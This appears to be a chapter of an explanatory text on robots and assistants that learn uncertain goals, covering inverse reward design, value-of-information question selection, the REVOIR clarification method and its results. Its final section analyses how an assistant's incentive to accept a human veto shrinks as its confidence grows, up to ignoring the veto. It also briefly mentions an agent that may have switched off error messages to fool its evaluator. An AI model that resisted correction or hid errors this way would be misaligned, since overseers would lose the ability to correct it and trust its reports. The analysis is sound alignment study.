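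Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the robot's starting position, and got the best results from the average behaviour in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Brown and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid where a demonstrator had crossed only white cells and the penalty for red cells was unknown. When the robot measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's, its most cautious plan avoided all red cells. When it used absolute reward, it crossed one red cell, because that route was shorter and white cells might carry a penalty too.

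### Too much caution

The main objection to avoiding whatever the readings dispute is that the robot also avoids good things. If the unfamiliar cell is a pot of gold worth 10, the detour scores −6 when the short route would have scored 6. The training environment gives the robot no reason to expect lava rather than gold. People buy new things for their homes, so a household robot that treats every new object as a possible hazard would be nearly useless.

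Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that the robot should use the posterior to decide what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develop the idea. This works when somebody can answer before the robot has to act. A car approaching an unknown object can't wait for an answer, so caution is the better default there. The system also has to choose its questions well, because a robot that asks about every unfamiliar object is also tiresome.

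### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask only when the remaining readings call for different actions. *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection* (Franzese, Celemin and Kober, 2020) describes a robot arm that learns to reach for a cup on a coaster. The person may have meant the cup or the coaster, but the robot doesn't need to know which while the two are together. If someone moves them apart, the robot groups the candidate objects by where each would send the arm, moves towards the largest group and waits for feedback. If the person pushes the arm towards the other goal, the robot eliminates every candidate in the wrong direction.

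In a study with 12 engineering students, this at least halved the teaching time compared with a robot that guessed and needed a full new demonstration after each mistake. A corrective push took about a second, while a demonstration took about two minutes. However, the method doesn't weigh how likely each candidate is against the burden of interrupting, so it would stop for a very unlikely reading as readily as for a likely one.

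Many systems instead choose the question with the largest expected information gain. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the probability of each reading. The gain from a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

information gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) · H(after that answer)

The value of information measures the expected improvement in what the system does:

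value = Σ P(answer) · (best expected reward after that answer) − (best expected reward now)

Suppose the assistant can ask a question that reveals for certain which reading is true, so that it can always book a flight with a reward of 10. After choice 2, the best flight without asking has an expected reward of 9.05, so asking would add about 0.95. After choice 3, the best flight without asking has an expected reward of only 6.06, so asking would add about 3.94. If having to answer is as bad for the traveller as losing 1 point of reward, the assistant should book without asking after choice 2 and ask after choice 3.

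Real answers are less reliable. Suppose the assistant offers the early nonstop and the late one-stop again, and the traveller chooses between them with the usual probabilities under each reading. After choice 2, this question is worth only 0.08, because the likely answer would leave the booking unchanged and the unlikely one would only restore the tie between E and S. After choice 3, the same question is worth 3.07, most of the value of a perfect answer.

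The two measures can rank questions differently. Suppose the traveller is also equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat, but the airline assigns seats at random. Asking about seats gains one bit of information. After choice 2, a question that fully reveals which of E, S and C is true gains only 0.74 bits. An assistant that maximises information gain therefore asks about seats, even though the answer is worth nothing because it can't change the booking.

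Ellis and colleagues describe similar waste in robotics, such as questions about reward weights that matter only in rare situations. They discuss an earlier method that finds two probable reward functions for which mistaking one for the other would do the most harm, then shows the person the best plan under each. After choice 3, the assistant would offer the early nonstop and the late one-stop. This method focuses on decisions, but it has to find the best plan for every reward function it considers.

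Ellis and colleagues instead let the designer specify when two reward functions count as similar, for example when they rank a set of plans the same way. For each possible answer q to a question, the system computes

E[P(q | R) · P(q | R′) · f(R, R′)] / E[P(q | R)]

R and R′ are two samples from the current posterior, and f is their similarity. Adding this up over the possible answers gives the average similarity the system expects among the readings left after the question. The system asks the question with the highest total. One set of samples is enough to compare all the questions. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of a reading's probability after the answer. The researchers report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

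### REVOIR

An assistant that talks with its user can ask a clarifying question, or it can try something and wait for the user to complain. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes REVOIR, a method that compares these two options. It needs no training because it uses existing language models for each part.

REVOIR represents its belief as a small set of particles, each a sentence about what the user might mean. The question-answering tests used five. A language model proposes the sentences from the conversation and may keep or drop earlier ones. It then scores each sentence from 0 to 10 on how well it fits what the user has said, and dividing each score by the total gives the sentence's weight. These scores aren't strictly likelihoods. If there are two sentences and they score 2 and 8, the first keeps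 a fifth of the weight even if the user has practically ruled it out.

To evaluate a question, REVOIR simulates the answer that a user with each intention would give. It updates the particles, drafts a response and has a language model score how well the response would serve each possible intention. The value of asking is the average value of acting on the updated belief, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer:

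V(ask) = E[V(act, after the answer) − C(question) − C(answer)]

If the assistant's response ends the conversation, the value of acting now is just its expected reward, R(act), after any cost of reading it. If the user can correct the response, acting also produces evidence:

V(act) = R(act) + E[R(act, after a correction) − C(correction)]

REVOIR asks its best question if V(ask) is higher than V(act), and otherwise acts. The researchers use "value of information" to mean the expected reward after the answer, without subtracting the expected reward now. Subtracting it would not change the decision, because the rule already compares asking with acting.

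Simulating whether every possible user would object to every response takes too long. REVOIR therefore estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest particle weight. If the leading interpretation has a weight of 0.4, the estimate is 60% for every response.

The travel example shows how corrections change the decision. Suppose asking a question subtracts 1 point and always gets a perfect answer. A correction happens only when the traveller gets the wrong flight, and it subtracts 3 points because the traveller has to complain and wait for a new booking.

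| Situation | Ask first | Book, no corrections | Book, corrections possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| After choice 2 | 9.00 | 9.05 | 9.72 |
| After choice 3 | 9.00 | 6.06 | 8.70 |

After choice 2, the assistant should book without asking and rely on the traveller to object if the booking is wrong, because an objection is unlikely. After choice 3, it should still ask. If it can't, it should book one of the cheap flights instead of the late nonstop, which was the best choice without corrections. The traveller can now reverse a bad guess, so avoiding one is no longer worth settling for the safer flight. This applies only to tickets that the traveller can change.

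Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that asking a question can't lower the best expected reward, ignoring any penalty for asking. The proof assumes that the answer changes only what the system knows, that the system updates by Bayes' rule with a correct model of the answers, and that it picks the best action from the same set with or without the answer. An assistant that would book the same flight after any answer gains nothing from asking.

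### What REVOIR achieved

One test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings. A language model played the user, and another graded the final answers from 0 to 1. In half of the tests, the assistant's answer ended the conversation. In the other half, the user could correct it. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Grade | Questions plus corrections | Grade |
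|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.544 | 3.07 | 0.562 |
| Same method, using information gain | 5.32 | 0.540 | 6.91 | 0.577 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Best of 20 ReAct attempts | 5.63 | 0.564 | 7.18 | 0.552 |
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

ReAct is a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting and decides when to ask. REVOIR's grades here were about the same as the other methods', and sometimes slightly lower. But it bothered the user less, and it was the only method whose total number of clarifications fell when corrections became possible. Questions and corrections carried no penalty as long as each message stayed within a set word limit, so REVOIR could use short corrections as evidence without being penalized. The limits in the table were 200 words for the assistant and 100 for the user.

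With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR got better grades than every version of ReAct. When users could make corrections, it got the best grades of all the interactive methods. Giving the ReAct versions more reasoning effort didn't consistently help, and they asked very few questions at any effort setting above the lowest. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers without considering whether they had understood the question.

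Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every interactive method that used the same model when it answered immediately with more than minimal reasoning, which is evidence against asking at all. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. The graders didn't penalise length, so it lost nothing by covering several meanings. For factual questions, a short list may well be better than an interruption, but an assistant booking a flight can't cover several readings by booking a flight for each.

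The other test, ADAPT, involves cooking in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. The best earlier system, a model fine-tuned to ask useful questions, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other systems could ask along the way, but it had the advantage of planning with the benchmark's own scoring rule, applied to the preferences it had inferred.

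Language models simulated the users in both tests. REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulated user, and its results held up when the simulated user gave a dismissive reply to one question in five. A small group of people also read CondAmbigQA conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user had accepted, but also ten of the 18 it had rejected. Real users may therefore offer fewer corrections than the simulated users did, and part of REVOIR's advantage depended on those corrections.

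REVOIR also looks only one step ahead. It can undervalue a question whose answer is useful only in combination with the answer to another.

### Asking about what the teaching left out

Merker and colleagues still choose questions by information gain, but they compute it over a different belief. In their October 2026 paper, a person demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee, taking care to avoid a laptop but paying little attention to how close the mug gets to people. A robot with an ordinary posterior takes that carelessness as evidence that distance to people hardly matters, so its first questions go towards correcting this false conclusion.

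Their robot first uses the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of relevance to sort the features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, such as distance to the laptop. For the neglected features, it discards what it inferred and treats every weight as equally plausible. It assumes that irrelevant features, such as distance to an apple on the table, have a weight near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so questions with a high information gain are mostly about them. The robot can also tell the person which features to consider when answering.

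In simulation, the corrected belief raised reward by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one kitchen task. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned after ten questions, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot misjudges which features the person neglected.

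In simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, performance with the explanations rose quickly and then fell. If people judge only the distance to a person, the robot can't learn from their answers how to trade it off against the laptop. One participant said they were unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The researchers suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

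### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

The value of information also gives a system a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the assistant is about to book the early nonstop, which is worth 10 if S or C is true. If E is true, it is worth −10 compared with booking nothing, because the traveller can't get a refund. After choice 2, booking at once has an expected reward of 8.11. If the assistant first shows the booking to the traveller, who vetoes it if E is true and approves it otherwise, the expected reward rises to 9.05. By its own estimate, the assistant does better by allowing the veto, even if it was never programmed to obey.

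In general, let U be the reward of an action compared with doing nothing. Acting at once is worth the average of U. Letting a well-informed person decide is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is at least as high. The difference is the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is. This difference is zero for an assistant that is certain its action is good, so the argument applies only to systems that keep several readings.

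The incentive to allow a veto fades as the posterior narrows. After choice 2, E has a probability of 9.5%, and allowing the veto is worth 0.95. One more choice like choice 2 reduces the veto's value to 0.12, and another reduces it to 0.01. If waiting for the traveller's approval costs 0.1 because fares may rise, the assistant will stop waiting after the second of those choices. REVOIR's estimate shrinks in the same way, because it is based on a predicted number of corrections that falls as the leading interpretation gains weight. In the tests with corrections, users could still object only because the researchers had built that into the conversation.

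The incentive is even weaker if people make mistakes. Suppose the traveller gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, the error rate used throughout the example. After choice 2, a veto would raise the probability of E only to about 48.5%. By the assistant's estimate, the booking would still be slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and ignoring the veto would have the better expected result.

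A confident assistant puts little value on a veto, which is a problem if its confidence is misplaced. In the example of the child's bedtime, the assistant became almost certain of S although the true reading wasn't on its list. It would have put almost no value on a veto just when the traveller had good reason to use one. A defender can answer that nothing is lost when the confidence is justified, since an assistant that has correctly worked out what the traveller wants doesn't need correcting, and one that gives in to the traveller's every mistake will book worse flights.

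The "none of these" reading helps in that case. It fitted the bookings far better than S did, so an assistant that had included it would have stayed uncertain and kept its reason to listen to the traveller. It doesn't help when a wrong reading fits the feedback well, as with the software agent whose evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent had switched off the error messages. A designer can instead require the assistant to obey a veto whatever its posterior. The assistant will then sometimes give up a good booking because the traveller vetoed it by mistake, and its obedience will depend on the rule staying in force, since its own estimates may favour ignoring the traveller.
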